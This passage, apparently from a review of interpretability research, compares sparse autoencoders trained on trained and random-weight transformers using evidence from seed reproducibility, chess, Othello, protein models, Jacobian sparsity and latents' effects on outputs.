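Agreement between seeds might also tell trained models from untrained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and trained on the same layer of GPT-2. A latent's reappearance rate is the share of the other 95 SAEs that have a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. The average rate was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in almost every other SAE, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

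The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5 could classify a latent as stable or unstable from its description alone with an accuracy of 0.88. Stable latents also had better detection scores.

An appendix applies the test to a GPT-2 with random weights. The model's latents got high detection scores but did not reappear reliably across seeds. If this result holds, reproducibility would distinguish trained from untrained models where readability does not. But the result is hard to reconcile with latents for single words, which should reappear because every seed receives the same word vectors from the random model. It needs repeating on other untrained models before anyone relies on it.

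Comparing two separately trained transformers is less useful for this purpose. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model from a different seed and matched each latent in the first model's SAE with the most similarly firing latent in the second's. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They take this as a sign that the latents are real. But a latent that reflects only the text would recur too, because both transformers process the same kind of text. For example, any two models with one vector per word would yield matching latents for "nature".

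### Chess, Othello and proteins

The clearest differences between trained and untrained models come from settings where researchers already know what a good latent should detect. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) uses two small transformers, one trained to predict the next move in chess and the other in Othello. The transcripts list moves without showing the board, so a model can track the position only by inferring it from the moves. Both models have eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. The chess model trained on 16 million human games and makes a legal move 99.8% of the time.

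The researchers listed 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), such as "there is a white knight on f3", and 128 for Othello (two colours on 64 squares). They then trained SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways.

Coverage measures how well the best single latent detects each property. For each property, it takes the highest F1 score that any latent achieves across several firing thresholds, then averages these scores over all properties.

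Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together reveal the position. On 1,000 games, the researchers find every latent that signals a property with at least 95% precision, meaning that the property is present at least 95% of the time when the latent fires. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever one of its latents fires, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

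The control was an SAE on a model with the same architecture but random weights. The table shows the best result for each, along with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels.

| Game and measure | SAE on random weights | SAE on trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
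| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is a more convincing measure than coverage. A latent that fired on every token would still score above zero on coverage, because some properties are common. In Othello, a given square holds a given colour in roughly a quarter of positions, so such a latent would have a precision of about 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.42. The trained model's coverage of 0.52 is not far above that. Reconstruction uses only latents with high precision, which excludes latents like this one, and the random models scored close to zero on it.

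Equal scores for trained and untrained models would have been informative here, because the position of a knight several moves ago is not part of the current token, and an SAE can find it only if the transformer has carried it forward. Heap and colleagues reply that games differ from language, where sparse events such as rare words line up with meanings. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) offers some support for this. Its dictionaries for another Othello model were far denser than those for language models. In the late MLPs, the average number of active latents was close to 128, the full width of the model.

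The reply explains why a random chess model might yield fewer readable latents than a random language model. But the two studies also used different tests. Heap and colleagues tested whether anyone could describe the latents, while Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the latents matched a list of properties that take some computation to find. A latent in the random chess model that fired on one particular move would fail Karvonen's test but might well pass Heap's.

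Results from protein models suggest that the choice of question matters a great deal. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with about 10,000 latents on each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small transformer trained on protein sequences, with amino acids as tokens. They compared the latents with 433 kinds of annotation, such as binding sites and structural motifs, from the protein database Swiss-Prot.

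An annotated region can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a latent may fire on only two of them. One latent fired on two positions in each of the test set's 45 proteins from one enzyme family and nowhere else. It had perfect precision, but its recall was 0.011 when counted by amino acid. Simon and Zou therefore count recall by region, which gives this latent a recall of 1. They treat a latent as matching an annotation if its F1 score exceeds 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

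By this standard, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched an annotation, covering up to 143 kinds in total. The model's own coordinates, which Simon and Zou call neurons, had at most 46 matches per layer. After Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, the SAE yielded no matching latents.

The shuffled model did have hundreds of latents strongly tied to a single type of amino acid. Proteins use about 20 standard amino acids, so many of these latents must have been near-duplicates. They resemble the latents for "trainers" and "papers" in untrained language models, and a language model could presumably describe them easily. A readability score might therefore have put the shuffled model close to the trained one, whereas a comparison with biological labels gave zero for the shuffled model and 2,548 for the trained one.

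Labelled tests cover only the properties that someone has labelled. Swiss-Prot accounts for fewer than 20% of the latents in the trained protein model, and the rest may be meaningless or may reflect biology that the database doesn't record. Ordinary text has no complete list of what a model should represent, although sparse probing works in a similar way for the few properties that have labels.

### Averages and thresholds

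How researchers summarize a measure can matter as much as the measure itself. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method for seeking concepts in small groups of a transformer's raw dimensions without training an SAE, and includes a control with random weights.

| Model | Average score, random weights | Average score, trained | Candidates scoring at least 0.75 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
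| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the random models achieve 36% to 52% of the trained models' gain over guessing. The count in the last column separates trained from random models much more clearly. The paper attributes the random models' gain to similarities between input embeddings that survive random layers, and suggests that the effect is stronger in Mistral because its vocabulary is smaller.

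The method can also search without being told what to look for. In 200 attempts per model, it found nothing in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma. In the random version of Mistral, it found one candidate, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". Each control used a single random seed, but the results fit the scatter plots for Pythia-6.9B, where the trained model has a kind of latent that the random ones lack.

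### Connections between latents

A trained transformer should also differ from an untrained one in how it computes each set of latents from the previous one. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* tests this with the Jacobian between SAEs on an MLP's input and output. Each entry is the rate at which one output latent changes with one input latent. With 32 latents active on each side, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries to consider per token.

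Suppose an MLP has two active input latents and two active output latents. In a sparse Jacobian such as (0.9, 0; 0, 0.7), each output latent depends on one input latent. In a dense one such as (0.4, 0.3; 0.35, 0.45), each depends on both, and it is harder to say what the MLP is doing. The experiments measure the share of entries that exceed various thresholds, over 10 million tokens at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. A small entry could in principle hide a large effect when the input latent changes a lot, but this was rare. In 97.7% of pairs, lowering the input latent by 1 changed the output latent by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted.

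With ordinary SAEs, the gap between the trained and re-randomized models was modest, so ordinary latents line up only slightly with the steps of the MLP's computation. Adding a term to the SAEs' loss that penalizes large Jacobian entries made the Jacobian much sparser for the trained model, but had a much smaller effect for the re-randomized one.

This is good evidence that the trained MLP has a simpler structure, because the same penalty acted on both models and only the trained one could satisfy it easily. The method covers one MLP at a time, and its formula applies to an older MLP design that most recent models no longer use. Counting entries above fixed sizes may also confuse sparsity with small overall scale, since a model whose latents all respond weakly would look sparse.

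### What a latent does to the output

Bricken and colleagues' argument from a latent's effect on the output needs no labels. SAE training doesn't use the part of the model that comes after the activations, so if the effect makes sense given when the latent fires, that agreement must be a property of the model.

One of the latents tested fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Multiplying its decoder direction by the weights between the MLP and the output gives its effect on each vocabulary item, and the tokens with the highest values were mostly pieces of Arabic characters. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When latents were held at their maximum during generation, the model wrote text that matched their descriptions.

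Asking Claude to pick out promoted tokens from a description applies the same idea to many latents at once, and latents beat neurons on this task. If Bricken and colleagues are right, latents from a shuffled transformer should do no better than guessing, because the later weights have not been fitted to the activations. If a trained model's latents also did no better than guessing, that would be real evidence against the dictionary.

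### From one layer to the middle of a deep model

The core argument holds at any depth, because an SAE's training doesn't involve the layers after it. But three things change in the residual stream of a deep transformer.

First, a latent's effect on the output is harder to calculate in a deep model. In a one-layer model, a latent's activation changes the output scores almost linearly, so multiplying a few matrices gives nearly the whole effect. Bricken and colleagues note that this near-linearity makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. In the middle of a deep model, the latent's direction also affects what many later layers compute, and the same multiplication gives only the part of the effect that reaches the output directly.

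That direct part is often unreadable in the middle layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) classifies latents in Gemma-2-2B and 9B by the tokens their decoder directions promote. A latent must meet three criteria to pass, including promoting tokens with similar meanings, judged by their embeddings, and concentrating its effect on few tokens. The share that passes is U-shaped over depth, with its lowest point in the middle layers. A mid-layer latent that fails may still matter, because later layers may turn it into something readable.

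Second, the token embeddings can make a latent's cause and effect appear to agree even in an untrained model. Many models, including GPT-2 and the Gemma family, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into predictions. Suppose such a model is untrained and an SAE has a latent that fires on "trainers" and whose decoder direction is that word's vector. The output score for each token is the overlap between its vector and the residual stream, so the latent also promotes "trainers" more than any other token.

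In the one-layer study, shuffling each weight matrix separately rules this out, but it could matter a good deal for SAEs on the residual stream. If the layers are random but the embeddings are trained, the list of promoted tokens would probably continue with related words such as "trainer" and "coach" and look even more convincing. This may partly explain the high share of readable effects in Gemma's early layers, where the residual vector is still close to the token's embedding. A sensible test would exclude the token that a latent fires on, and its close relatives, before judging whether the promoted tokens fit the description.

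Third, measuring a latent's whole effect requires changing the latent and running the rest of the model, and these interventions need their own baselines. Lin and colleagues steered a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning and measured its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. Steering latents with high nonlocality raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but steering random latents raised it by 3.6, so most of the gain did not depend on which latents they chose. Korznikov and colleagues' causal editing test had a similar problem, since a collapsed SAE scored 0.485 on it.

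The outcome can also depend on the SAE. Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-token latent could destroy the model's prediction of that token with one family of SAEs, but with another family on the same model, something else replaced the lost latent almost immediately. The effect of adding or removing a given direction is a property of the model, as Bricken and colleagues argued, but the SAE determines which direction is tested.

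Adapting the argument to the middle of a deep model would therefore require removing a latent, recording which next tokens become less likely, and checking whether the latent's description predicts them. The controls would include random directions of the same size at the same layer and latents from an untrained (step-0) model. The test has to measure the change in predictions rather than the change in loss, because an untrained model's loss is close to chance whatever is removed.

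The same test could distinguish a full SAE from one with a frozen decoder. If a latent's decoder direction is random, removing the latent would subtract a mostly arbitrary vector, and the affected tokens would probably have little to do with the latent's description.
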